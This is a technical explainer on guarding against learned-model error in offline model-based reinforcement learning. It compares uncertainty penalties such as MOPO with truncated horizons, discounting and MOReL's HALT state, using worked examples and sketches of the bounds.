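# Uncertainty penalties and shorter planning horizons as responses to model error

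## Model error and the two ways of guarding against it

Model-based reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a long series of decisions. The agent uses past experience to learn a model that predicts what each action leads to, then works out how to act by trying things in the model instead of in the world. It therefore needs less real experience, which matters when the experience comes from a robot that can break or a patient who can suffer harm. A characteristic problem with these methods is that every learned model is wrong somewhere, and some plans score well in the model only because of its errors.

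Researchers guard against model error in two main ways. One is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain, so that a plan involving unfamiliar situations needs a higher predicted reward before the agent prefers it. The other is to shorten the horizon by having the agent rely on the model for fewer steps or give later rewards less weight. The two differ most in how they treat distant consequences, but comparing them is difficult because "shortening the horizon" covers four procedures that themselves treat those consequences quite differently.

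### States, rewards and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a sequence of steps. At each step the agent observes a state (such as a robot's joint angles and speeds), takes an action (such as a set of motor torques) and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a drone that serves as a flying base station for mobile phones. Hovering over a dense crowd brings the most reward right now, but the battery is low. Leaving to recharge means less reward now but saves the mission.

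The agent's goal is therefore a high return, the sum of all rewards with later ones scaled down:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 10 steps at γ = 0.9. The effective horizon is not a cutoff, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight.

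A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a given state. Learning one usually involves bootstrapping, in which the agent adds the reward it has just received to the discounted value estimate of the next state and uses the sum as the target for the current state. This lets the agent learn before the task ends, but because each estimate depends on another, an error in one state's value can spread to the states that lead to it.

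### How a learned model goes wrong

A learned model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward too. Engineers fit it to recorded transitions as they would any other predictor. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input produces a rollout, a sequence of simulated steps. Model error is the difference between what the model predicts and what the real environment does.

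Uncertainty about a prediction comes in two forms. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, which more data will not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. Researchers commonly estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble, several models fitted to the same data, and measuring how far their predictions differ. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with two slot-machine arms in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their dataset contained only pulls of the first arm, which paid out at random half the time. The models' predictions were close for that arm despite its randomness, and differed about ten times as much for the arm that nobody had pulled. This disagreement is only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Bista also warns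 that ensembles miss some kinds of shift away from the training data.

A model that is accurate from one step to the next can be useless over many steps, because errors compound. Suppose each prediction is off by 0.01 and the environment stretches any difference between two states by 10 per cent a step. After 10 steps the simulated state may be off by 0.16, and after 50 steps by almost 12. If the environment instead shrinks differences by 10 per cent a step, as a well-damped machine might, the error never passes 0.1. Long-range error therefore depends on the system's dynamics as well as on one-step accuracy. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They varied the system, the data collection and the model's training, on simulated and real-world data, and found that the system's dynamics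 had the most influence on the size and shape of long-range error.

The arithmetic above also understates the error, since it holds the one-step error constant. In practice, a rollout drifts into states that the training data never covered, where each prediction is worse than the last. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, showed this effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They recorded 450 steps of hopping in the simulator and replayed the same actions in the learned model 1,000 times. The regular up-and-down motion disappeared, and the predictions spread further and further apart.

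Compounding errors would be a problem even for a plan chosen at random. Optimisation adds a second problem, called model exploitation, in which the search for good plans tends to select those that the model overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth exactly zero, and a model's errors about them average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will, on average, appear to be worth about 3.2. With a million such plans, that figure rises to nearly 5. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger search finds larger errors. A model that is right on average doesn't prevent this, because the agent acts on the plan with the highest estimate.

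Policies do not always exploit errors in their models. When Janner and colleagues compared the returns their model predicted for a Hopper policy with the returns the policy earned, the two were closely correlated, and on their other tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. They had trained on short rollouts with an ensemble, and their agent kept gathering new data. The new data matter a good deal, because if the model overestimates the return from some behavior, the agent tries it and the results correct the model.

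### Learning from a fixed dataset, and how researchers score it

Offline reinforcement learning removes that correction. The agent must learn a policy from a fixed dataset that another policy or a person has already collected, with no further interaction with the environment, so no new data can correct the model's errors. The two responses to model error therefore matter most in this setting, and much of the research on them uses it.

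The usual testing ground is a benchmark that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) introduced in *D4RL*. Each task pairs a dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator for scoring the finished policy. Three of the tasks involve simple simulated bodies: Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, a flat running figure. The datasets for these bodies differ in the quality of the behaviour they record:

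- "Random" data come from an untrained policy.
- "Medium" data come from a policy whose training the researchers stopped early.
- "Medium-replay" data hold everything the learner saw on its way to that medium level. Some papers call this dataset "mixed".
- "Medium-expert" data combine expert behaviour with much weaker behaviour in equal parts.

Distant consequences matter more in other D4RL tasks. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must cross a maze and is rewarded only when it reaches the goal. The recorded journeys often lead elsewhere, so a good policy has to join pieces of different ones.

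Researchers report results as normalised scores, in which a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The score is the policy's average return minus the random policy's return, divided by the difference between the expert and random returns, and multiplied by 100. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses D4RL and lists the HalfCheetah reference returns as −280.18 for random and 12,135.0 for expert, so a raw return of 6,000 becomes a score of about 51. Scores can exceed 100. A score alone doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, and the variation can be wide. One of the best-known penalty methods scored 63.3 on the HalfCheetah medium-expert data, with a standard deviation of 38.0 over six runs.

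The normalised score uses undiscounted return, so a reward at the end of an episode counts as much as one at the start. The standard locomotion tasks run for 1,000 steps, so an agent that trains at γ = 0.99, with an effective horizon of 100 steps, already optimises a more short-sighted objective than the one the benchmark measures.

### Subtracting a penalty

The uncertainty penalty fits in one formula. Where the model predicts reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, the agent optimises

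r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

instead. Here u(s,a) is an estimate of how wrong the model may be at that point, and λ sets how much reward a unit of uncertainty costs. The rest of the learning procedure can stay as it was. The best-known version comes from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*. Each model in their ensemble predicts a spread as well as a next state, and they take the widest of those spreads as u. They prove that the method has a performance guarantee when u is an admissible error estimate, one never smaller than the true model error, and they concede that their practical u comes with no such assurance. They therefore leave λ for the user to tune.

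The uncertainty penalty changes neither the discount factor nor the length of the plan. A reward 50 steps away keeps its ordinary weight, and the method subtracts a penalty at each uncertain step on the way to it. If the plan stays in familiar states, the total penalty is close to zero, however long the plan is. A plan may also cross a short uncertain stretch and return to familiar states if the rewards beyond it outweigh the penalty. Yu and colleagues count this as an advantage over MOReL, a method that Kidambi and colleagues published at about the same time, which ends the simulated episode once uncertainty passes a hard threshold.

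The penalty's effect depends on the uncertainty estimate u. When u is too low, the penalty does little to stop a plan that exploits model error, and when u is high, the agent avoids unfamiliar options even if they are good. In the slot-machine example of Ni and colleagues, a large enough λ makes the agent always choose the familiar arm, even when the other arm pays more.

### Four things called a shorter horizon

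The table shows the value an agent would assign now to a single reward of 100 that arrives in 50 steps. The unmodified discount factor is 0.99, and the figures come from simple arithmetic.

| Procedure | Present value of the reward | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 60.5 | The discount factor and an accurate model |
| Uncertainty penalty, with a toll of 0.5 on each step | About 41 | The uncertainty estimate along the way |
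| Plan 10 steps and ignore the rest | 0 | The number of steps |
| Lower the discount factor to 0.9 | About 0.5 | The new discount factor |
| Simulate 10 steps, then bootstrap | 60.5 if the value function is right | The value function at step 10 |
| Stop at step 30 because the model is uncertain there | 0, or whatever the value function supplies | The uncertainty estimate, and the rule for what follows the stop |

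The bluntest of these is to plan h steps ahead and ignore the rest. Bista describes the usual form: the planner searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward over h steps, carries out only the first action, and then plans again from the resulting state. Replanning lets the agent recover from small prediction errors. It also moves the window forward, so the planner eventually considers distant events, though it may do so too late. If the drone needs 20 steps to reach its charger and the planner looks 10 steps ahead, hovering over the crowd looks best until the battery is too low to reach the charger.

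Lowering the discount factor keeps every consequence in the sum but gives distant ones less weight. *POMRL* (2022) calls the lowered value the guidance discount factor, as distinct from the evaluation discount factor used to judge the result, and looks for the guidance value that gives the smallest loss under the evaluation factor. The best guidance value rises as data accumulate and the model improves. But any given value shrinks distant rewards by the same amount however well the model predicts them. At γ = 0.9, an agent will refuse to give up one unit of reward today for 100 units 50 steps from now, even if it can predict every step in between perfectly.

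A third procedure simulates k steps and then bootstraps from a value function, which estimates the return beyond step k. Janner and colleagues built their method on this idea. They start each rollout from a state in the real data, simulate a few steps, and give the simulated transitions to an ordinary learning algorithm that trains a policy and a value function together. The task can last 1,000 steps even though each rollout lasts only a few. The agent relies on the model for fewer steps at a time but gives the future the same weight.

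The learned value estimate can also be wrong, and in offline learning it tends to be too high for actions that the dataset lacks. Ni and colleagues write the estimate from an H-step rollout as the sum of H simulated rewards and a final value estimate, which the discount multiplies by γᴴ. At γ = 0.99, the final value estimate has a weight of 95 per cent after a 5-step rollout and 13 per cent after a 200-step one. A shorter rollout therefore exposes the agent less to the model's errors but more to the value function's, and the better length depends on which of the two is worse.

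Planning h steps and bootstrapping after k steps are both forms of fixed truncation, since they stop every rollout or plan after the same number of steps. Neither needs an uncertainty estimate, so errors in such an estimate don't affect them. But they also stop just as early where the model is accurate as where it is inaccurate.

Uncertainty-triggered truncation stops a rollout only when estimated uncertainty passes a threshold. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already applied this idea by choosing a planning horizon for each state from a learned estimate of accumulated model error. Ni and colleagues stress the difference between ending the task and ending only the simulation. If the stop counts as the end of the task, all later reward is zero. If only the simulation ends, the agent bootstraps, using a value estimate in place of the rewards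 it did not simulate. Setting later reward to zero also changes which plans score well. When each step earns a positive reward, stopping early lowers the total, which keeps the agent near its data. When each step has a negative reward, a plan could gain by heading for the uncertain region unless the designer adds a penalty for stopping.

"Horizon" can also mean the number of predictions a model makes in sequence. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) trains a model to predict the outcome of several actions at once, so covering 50 steps in chunks of five takes ten predictions. Errors therefore compound over fewer predictions, but the model still covers all 50 steps. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that some other ways of shortening the horizon leave an offline learner unable to identify the best policy.

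### Penalties and short rollouts in the same algorithm

The two responses can be combined, and the early offline methods often used both. MOPO's practical algorithm draws a state from the dataset and runs h steps in the model, with a randomly chosen ensemble member at each step. It subtracts an uncertainty penalty, λu, from every simulated reward and passes the results, mixed with real data, to a standard learner that has its own value function. It therefore adds an uncertainty penalty to fixed truncation with bootstrapping. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) still describes offline model-based methods as often limited to conservative value function updates or short imagined rollouts.

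Ni and colleagues explain that methods pair short rollouts with a penalty because short rollouts limit compounding error and the penalty holds down inflated value estimates. Their own method drops the penalty, lets rollouts run long, and stops them where the ensemble disagrees, so researchers don't have to combine the two, though they usually do. When a method that uses both beats an older one on D4RL, the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

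## One small decision problem solved under each response

The differences between these procedures are easiest to see in a problem small enough to solve by hand, such as the invented one below. An agent chooses one of four plans and follows it for 20 steps. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is their sum.

| Plan | Reward a step, steps 1–10 | Reward a step, steps 11–20 | Total the model predicts | True total |
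|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Delayed harm | 2 | −5 | −30 | −30 |
| Model error | 0.5 | 0 (the model predicts 10) | 105 | 5 |

The model predicts the first three plans exactly, including the losses in the second half of Delayed harm. It is wrong only about the last 10 steps of Model error. The uncertainty estimate u is 0 everywhere except on those 10 steps, where it is 4, so with λ = 3 the penalty is 12 on each of them.

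Steady is the best plan, but the model ranks Model error above it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it makes this kind of reversal, ranking one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper also offers a graded version, which counts a reversal only if both gaps exceed a tolerance. Here the model puts Model error 85 ahead of Steady when it is actually 15 behind, so the reversal counts at any tolerance below 15. Delayed harm involves no reversal, since it comes last both in the model and in reality. It endangers only an agent that disregards part of what the model correctly predicts.

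### What the agent chooses

For each procedure, the next table gives the score of every plan, the plan with the highest score, and what that plan actually earns.

| Procedure | Wait | Steady | Delayed harm | Model error | Choice | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full horizon, no safeguard | 0 | 20 | −30 | 105 | Model error | 5 |
| 10-step horizon, later reward ignored | 0 | 10 | 20 | 5 | Delayed harm | −30 |
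| Full horizon, discount factor 0.9 | 0 | 8.8 | 1.7 | 26.0 | Model error | 5 |
| Full horizon, discount factor 0.7 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 | Delayed harm | −30 |
| Full horizon, penalty with λ = 3 | 0 | 20 | −30 | −15 | Steady | 20 |
| Same penalty, u understated as 1 | 0 | 20 | −30 | 75 | Model error | 5 |
| Same penalty, u overstated by 0.5 | 0 | −10 | −60 | −45 | Wait | 0 |

The 10-step horizon protects the agent from Model error, whose false rewards all lie beyond step 10. But the losses of Delayed harm also lie beyond step 10, so the agent ends up 35 worse off than with no safeguard. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of safety problems in learned models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a short rollout may be useful for training and still leave out consequences that should decide the choice.

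The closest published counterpart is in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. At each step of its task, a greedy action gives a reward of 1 and a patient action gives 0. Taking the greedy action even once brings a penalty of M at the end, beyond the learner's shortened horizon. A learner that maximises reward within that horizon takes the greedy action every time. M can be arbitrarily large, so the loss can be too, and neither more data nor a better model would reduce it. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), which studies language-model agents, bounds a related loss. If the decisive rewards fall just past a lookahead of k steps in a task of H steps, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to H/(k+1).

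No fixed horizon makes the agent choose Steady. It chooses Delayed harm at horizons of up to 10 steps and Model error from 12 steps on, and the two tie at 15 when the horizon is 11 steps. No discount factor makes it choose Steady either. As γ falls, the choice switches from Model error to Delayed harm at about γ = 0.79.

These failures occur because the real harm and the false reward both happen to begin at step 11. If the losses of Delayed harm began at step 6 instead, every horizon from 6 to 10 steps would lead to Steady. A fixed horizon works when it is long enough to include the harm and short enough to exclude the error, which is impossible in some problems.

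The penalty instead separates the two plans by the model's uncertainty, taking 120 off Model error, where the model is uncertain, and nothing off Delayed harm, whose losses the agent counts in full. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff between predicted reward and reliability for a walking robot's controller trained inside a learned model. Without a penalty, the controller earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. A stronger penalty reduced both and narrowed the gap between the reward in the model and the reward under the simulator's true dynamics.

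### How large the penalty has to be

The uncertainty penalty subtracts λu from the predicted reward on each of the last 10 steps of Model error, so its score is 105 − 10λu. Steady scores 20, so the agent prefers Steady when λu exceeds 8.5.

An admissible penalty has to be larger. The model overstates the reward by 10 on each of those steps, so λu must be at least 10. Yu and colleagues state their guarantee for errors in predicting the next state and extend it to a learned reward by treating the reward as part of the state. At λu = 10 the penalised score of Model error is 5, its true return, and with any larger penalty the score is an underestimate.

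When λu is between 8.5 and 10, the penalty is too small to be admissible, but the agent still chooses correctly. At λu = 9, for instance, it values Model error at 15, three times what the plan earns, but still chooses Steady, which is worth more than 15. The penalty needed depends on the value of the alternative. If Steady were worth only 6 in total, λu would have to exceed 9.9. An admissible penalty is safe whatever the alternatives are worth, so it has to be larger than this one choice requires.

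### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Suppose u is 1 on the uncertain steps when it should be 4. The penalty falls to 3 a step, Model error keeps a score of 75, and the agent chooses it. The estimate is wrong on only 10 of the 80 steps in the four plans, so a check of its average accuracy could look reassuring. But all 10 steps are in the plan the agent picks, and the agent picks that plan because the estimate is too low on them. Wang and colleagues make the general point that an estimate can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated on the plans an optimiser selects.

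Overestimating u makes the agent too cautious. If u is 0.5 too high on every step of every plan except Wait, the penalty takes an extra 30 off each of those plans. Steady drops to −10, and the agent chooses Wait. The slot-machine agent of Ni and colleagues similarly forgoes reward when a large penalty confines it to the familiar arm, but their ensemble was right to be uncertain about the other arm, whereas here there is nothing to be uncertain about.

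Yu and colleagues advise raising λ when u understates the error and lowering it when u overstates it. In the example, this advice works only for the understatement. With u understated as 1, any λ above 8.5 brings the agent back to Steady. With u overstated by 0.5, a λ below 2.1 leads to Model error and a λ above 2.1 leads to Wait, so no setting leads to Steady. With an overstatement of 0.4, only a λ between 2.125 and 2.5 would work. Because λ multiplies every uncertainty estimate by the same amount, it can correct estimates that are too small throughout, but it can't remove a penalty on familiar steps without also weakening the penalty on steps where the model is wrong. An offline agent also can't try several values of λ in the real environment to see which works.

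With the 10-step horizon, which doesn't use u, the agent chooses Delayed harm both times, at a cost of 30. Adding the penalty to the 10-step horizon makes no difference when u is accurate, because u is 0 on every step inside the horizon.

The two mistakes have different effects again under uncertainty-triggered truncation. Suppose the agent stops a rollout where u passes 2 and counts nothing after the stop. The rollout for Model error then stops after step 10 with a score of 5, the other plans run to the end, and the agent chooses Steady. An overstatement of 0.5 does no damage because it stays below the threshold, whereas the penalty counts it 20 times. An understated u of 1 does more damage than it did under the penalty, because the rollout never stops and Model error keeps its full score of 105.

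### When the short horizon does better

If Delayed harm is no longer a choice and u is still understated as 1, the agent with the 10-step horizon scores Steady at 10 and Model error at 5, so it chooses Steady and earns 20. With the penalty, the agent still scores Model error at 75, so it chooses that and earns 5. The fixed horizon is the better safeguard here because it doesn't rely on the faulty estimate and there is no delayed harm for it to miss.

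The choice depends on the length of the horizon. The planner chooses Steady at any horizon from 1 to 10 steps. At 11 steps the plan includes the first false reward, and Model error beats Steady by 15 to 11. Choosing the length therefore requires knowing roughly when the model goes wrong. Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020) point out in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that this knowledge is usually missing, because the best horizon depends on how large the errors in the model and the value function are, and both are hard to estimate in practice.

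### Adding a value estimate at the cut

Ignoring everything after step 10 is the same as assigning a value of 0 to every state reached at step 10. That value happens to be correct for Model error, but it is 10 too low for Steady and 50 too high for Delayed harm, which is why the agent chose Delayed harm. A planner that bootstraps replaces the zero with a learned value for the state where each plan stops.

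If those values are exact, the 10-step planner scores the four plans at 0, 20, −30 and 5, their true returns, and chooses Steady. The same holds for a cut at any other step, provided the model is right up to the cut. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) states the general result that even a one-step plan is optimal with the optimal value function at its end. According to the paper, the practical question is how much error in the value estimate the planner can tolerate.

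In the example, Model error has earned 5 when the agent cuts the rollout at step 10 and adds an estimate of the value of the state reached. The agent's choice switches at an estimate of 15, which ties Model error with Steady at 20. The true value, 0, gives a total of 5, so the agent chooses Steady. An estimate of 100 gives 105, so the agent chooses Model error, as it would have without cutting the rollout. The agent could easily arrive at 100, since a value function trained on the model's own predictions for steps 11 to 20 would learn that figure, and offline value estimates tend to be too high even without such training.

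Uncertainty-triggered truncation has the same weakness if the agent bootstraps after stopping. The agent ends the simulation at the uncertain stretch, but then adds a value estimate that contains the same mistake.

### What the example assumes

The example favours truncation in that the model's error begins late. Some models behave roughly like that. In 2019 Janner and colleagues judged their model accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps but found rollouts of 500 steps too inaccurate to learn from. Other models' predictions deteriorate almost at once. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a model of how users respond to rewards for watching adverts. The model's predictions deteriorated substantially after one or two simulated steps, and the researchers limited their rollouts to a single step.

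A second assumption is that the agent commits to one plan and learns nothing along the way. An agent that replanned at every step and could switch to Steady without losing reward would abandon Delayed harm after two steps, because its 10-step window would then contain eight rewards of 2 and two losses of 5, a total of 6 against Steady's 10. An agent that chose Model error and noticed the missing reward at step 11 could spend the last 9 steps on Steady and finish with 14 instead of 5. Switching would not help in the greedy-action task, where a single greedy step brings on the penalty.

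The example also assumes that u is high where the model is wrong. If the model failed to predict the losses of Delayed harm and u remained 0 there, the plan would appear to earn 40. The penalty would not lower that figure, and the agent would choose the plan.

The comparison depends mostly on the error coming late. If the two halves of Model error are swapped, the model predicts the false 10 a step during the first 10 steps. The plan then scores 100 over a 10-step horizon and 10 over a 1-step horizon, where Delayed harm scores 2. The agent chooses Model error at every horizon. The penalty doesn't depend on when the error occurs, so with λ = 3 and an accurate u, the plan still scores −15 and the agent still chooses Steady.

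*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) records a real error of this immediate kind. A language model was simulating a text adventure when the agent tried to dance in a closet. The model generated a reply that dancing was impossible there, followed by an announcement that the score had gone up by ten points. The agent then tried singing. A one-step rollout would have included the entire false reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a very inaccurate model is safe if planning extends barely beyond a single step, but the proof assumes that the agent knows the reward function and that the model errs only in predicting the next state.

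## What the theory of uncertainty penalties proves and assumes

In the four-plan example, the penalty worked because u was high on the steps where the model was wrong and λ was large enough for the plans being compared. Yu and colleagues prove a more general result. If u is admissible and λ takes a value they derive from the discount factor and the size of the rewards, then any policy's penalised return in the model is at most its return in the real environment. The proof is short, but one step in it makes the required penalty large over long horizons.

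### From an error in one step to an error in the return

For example, a robot might earn a reward of 1 for each step it begins upright and nothing after a fall. It has a 1 per cent chance of falling at every step, but the learned model predicts that it never falls. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the return under the model is 100. The true return V satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, because the robot earns 1 now, has a 99 per cent chance of staying upright, and has its future rewards discounted by 0.99. This gives V ≈ 50.3, so the model overstates the return by about 49.7.

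Yu and colleagues break such a gap into one-step pieces with a telescoping lemma, which they adapt from a 2018 paper by Luo and colleagues. Imagine running the policy for j steps in the model and then switching to the real environment for good. With j = 0 this mixture earns the true return, and as j grows without limit it earns the return in the model. Going from j to j + 1 changes a single transition, which the model now makes in place of the real environment. Everything after that transition happens in the real environment either way. The change in return is therefore the difference between the true values of the two next states, discounted to that step:

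G(s,a) = average true value of the next state the model predicts − average true value of the next state that really follows

Adding up the changes over all j gives

return in the model − true return = γ × E[G(s₀,a₀) + γG(s₁,a₁) + γ²G(s₂,a₂) + …]

where E stands for the average over rollouts in the model. For the robot, the model's next state is always upright and worth 50.3, while the real one is upright 99 per cent of the time, so G is 1 per cent of 50.3, or 0.503. The discount weights add up to 100, and 0.99 × 100 × 0.503 recovers the gap.

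The states in this sum come from rollouts in the model, so the agent can generate them without acting in the real environment. But G also contains the true value function, which the agent doesn't have.

### The bound and the penalty

Yu and colleagues therefore replace G with an upper bound that depends only on how far the model's prediction is from the truth. One way to measure this is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictions give to any event. In the robot's case it is 0.01, because the model puts the chance of a fall at zero and the true chance is 1 per cent. If every reward lies between 0 and r_max, the true value of any state lies between 0 and c = r_max/(1−γ). If a prediction misplaces 1 per cent of the probability, the average value computed from it is off by at most 1 per cent of c. In general, the size of G is at most c times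 the distance.

The paper states this bound for rewards between −r_max and r_max, but its constant is too small by a factor of two for that range. Values can then run from −c to c, so moving 1 per cent of the probability from the best state to the worst lowers the expected value by 2 per cent of c. The examples below keep rewards between 0 and 1, where the constant is right.

An admissible u is at least as large as the distance at every state and action. Setting λ = γc and substituting gives the main inequality:

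true return ≥ E[(r₀ − λu₀) + γ(r₁ − λu₁) + γ²(r₂ − λu₂) + …]

The right-hand side is the return of a rollout in the model with λu subtracted from each reward. An agent that maximises it maximises a lower bound on its return in the real environment.

The penalty applies at the step where the model's prediction may be wrong, and it covers everything that could follow from the mistake. Suppose the model leaves out a small chance of a wrong turn that leads to damage 50 steps later. An admissible u is positive at the turn, and c is large enough to cover the loss of all possible later reward, so no further penalty is needed when the damage occurs.

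### Why long horizons make the penalty heavy

That generous c also means the guarantee requires large penalties. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, c is 100 and λ is 99, so a total variation error of 0.01 reduces the reward at that step by 0.99, nearly the maximum reward for a step. With γ = 0.9, c is 10 and the same error reduces the reward by 0.09. The table shows this calculation for the robot.

| Discount factor | λ | Penalty per step | Return in the model | True return | Penalised return |
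|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.09 | 10 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 9.99 | 1,000 | 91.0 | −8,990 |

The penalised return is below the true return in every row, as the theory guarantees. At γ = 0.9 the two are almost equal, but at γ = 0.999 the penalised return is negative, which makes it useless as a lower bound because the rewards are never negative. A longer horizon loosens the bound in two ways. λ grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), because an error at each step can lose more future reward, and the penalty is added up over more steps.

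This can lead to bad choices. Suppose the robot could instead stand still, which earns a reward of 0.1 a step and which the model predicts perfectly. At γ = 0.99 standing still is worth 10, so the agent prefers it to walking, whose penalised return is 1, and loses about 40 in true return. At γ = 0.9 it walks. The loss at the longer horizon arises because c is set as if each fall destroyed a future worth 100. The robot would probably have fallen later anyway, so a fall destroys only 50.3. A penalty based on that figure would give a penalised return of exactly 50.3, but to set that penalty the agent would need to know the true value function.

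Total variation is even harsher when the environment is deterministic. Two certain predictions of different next states have a distance of 1 even if the states are a millimetre apart, so the smallest error incurs a penalty of 99 at γ = 0.99. Yu and colleagues offer an alternative, the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the states are. For two certain predictions, it is the distance between the predicted states. The constant c then becomes the maximum rate at which the true value can change with distance between states. If that rate is 5 per unit of distance, a prediction that is off by 0.01 incurs a penalty of about 0.05. The rate may be enormous near a cliff edge, and Yu and colleagues concede that in offline learning an assumed limit on it is generally impossible to verify. They prefer total variation unless the designer already knows something about the environment.

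### The guarantee for the learned policy

A lower bound on each policy's return doesn't yet show that the policy the agent ends up with is a good one. Let ε(π) be the discounted total of u along the rollouts of a policy π in the model. Yu and colleagues prove that the learned policy's true return is at least

true return of π − 2λε(π)

for every policy π at once. The uncertainty in this formula is what the comparison policy π meets, so the learned policy is nearly as good as any policy that keeps to situations where u is small.

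The argument takes four steps:

1. The learned policy's true return is at least its penalised return, by the main inequality.
2. Its penalised return is at least that of π, because the agent chose the policy with the highest.
3. The penalised return of π is its return in the model minus λε(π).
4. The model may underrate π, but by no more than λε(π).

The factor of two comes from the last two steps. One accounts for the penalty, and the other for the possibility that the model already underestimated the return of π.

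The model learned from the experience of the policy that collected the data, so u should be small wherever that policy goes, and the learned policy should do about as well as that policy or better. This assumes that u is small there, which the theorem doesn't prove. If the model is perfect and u is zero everywhere, the learned policy is optimal.

The theorem also describes a trade-off in how much total uncertainty a policy is allowed. A larger budget δ admits better policies but raises the deduction 2λδ. The designer never has to choose δ, because the inequality holds for every budget, and Yu and colleagues say that the algorithm therefore finds the optimal balance automatically. The proof establishes only that the guarantee is as good as the best budget makes it, and even that guarantee may be weak. For the walking robot at γ = 0.99, 2λε(π) is 198 and the true return of walking is 50.3,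 so the theorem guarantees nothing. At γ = 0.9 it guarantees a return of at least 7.4 out of a possible 9.2.

### MOReL's hard version

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), which gives the other early guarantee, divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown instead of grading the error. A pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the model's total variation error there is at most some small α. Otherwise it is unknown, even if the model happens to be right about it.

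They then build a pessimistic version of the model, in which known pairs keep their predicted transitions and rewards. An unknown pair leads to an added state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. In the theorem κ equals R_max, the largest absolute value a reward can have, so with R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99 the agent's return from HALT onwards is −100, the worst possible. Reaching HALT is therefore never better than carrying on, even when every step of the task has a negative reward.

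Kidambi and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's value in this pessimistic model and its true value from both sides. The pessimistic value can exceed the true one by at most the sum of two terms, one for errors about the starting state and one equal to 2γR_max α/(1−γ)². The second covers the small errors that the agent tolerates without penalty in known pairs. With R_max = 1, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 198, while returns range from −100 to 100. With γ = 0.9, it is 1.8, while returns range from −10 to 10. This guarantee also weakens steeply as the horizon grows.

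In the other direction, the pessimistic value can fall short of the true value by at most those same terms plus 2R_max/(1−γ) multiplied by γᵀ, where T is the step at which the policy first reaches an unknown state-action pair. At γ = 0.99, this extra term is 121 R_max if T is 50 and 1.3 R_max if T is 500, so the bound is almost as tight for a policy that reaches unknown pairs late as for one that never does. Applying the bound to the optimal policy limits how far MOReL's policy can fall short of it.

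The two methods differ most clearly when a plan crosses a little unfamiliar ground. Suppose a robot can stay in a familiar area with a reward of 0.5 per step, for a discounted return of 50 at γ = 0.99. It can instead cross three unfamiliar steps with no reward to reach an area with a reward of 1 per step. The model's error on each unfamiliar step is at most 0.05. The uncertainty penalty is then 4.95 per unfamiliar step, and the return from crossing is 82.3 after the penalties, so the robot crosses. Even if every such error led to a dead end with no reward, the true return from crossing would be 83.2. Under MOReL with α = 0.01, the first unfamiliar step leads to HALT, so the return from crossing is −99 and the robot stays.

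Yu and colleagues describe this advantage of a soft penalty as only potential, and it depends on u being the right size. MOReL only needs its uncertainty estimate to fall on the correct side of a threshold.

Kidambi and colleagues also prove a limit on what any offline method can do. They construct a corridor of states with a reward only at the far end. The dataset contains one step forward, one step back and what happens at the end. For most of the states in between, it doesn't show which of three actions leads forward. At γ = 0.99 the corridor has about 47 states, and a learner that starts at the near end needs at least 10,000 steps on average to reach the reward, far beyond its effective horizon of 100. In examples of this kind, the unavoidable loss matches the loss that MOReL's bound allows, up to a logarithmic factor. So in the worst case, some of the steep dependence on the horizon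 would remain under any offline algorithm.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

The proof of the penalty's lower bound assumes nothing about the real environment except that it differs from the model by no more than u. The bound therefore holds for every environment that close to the model. The penalised return underestimates the lowest return the policy would earn in any of them, and it takes little compute to calculate.

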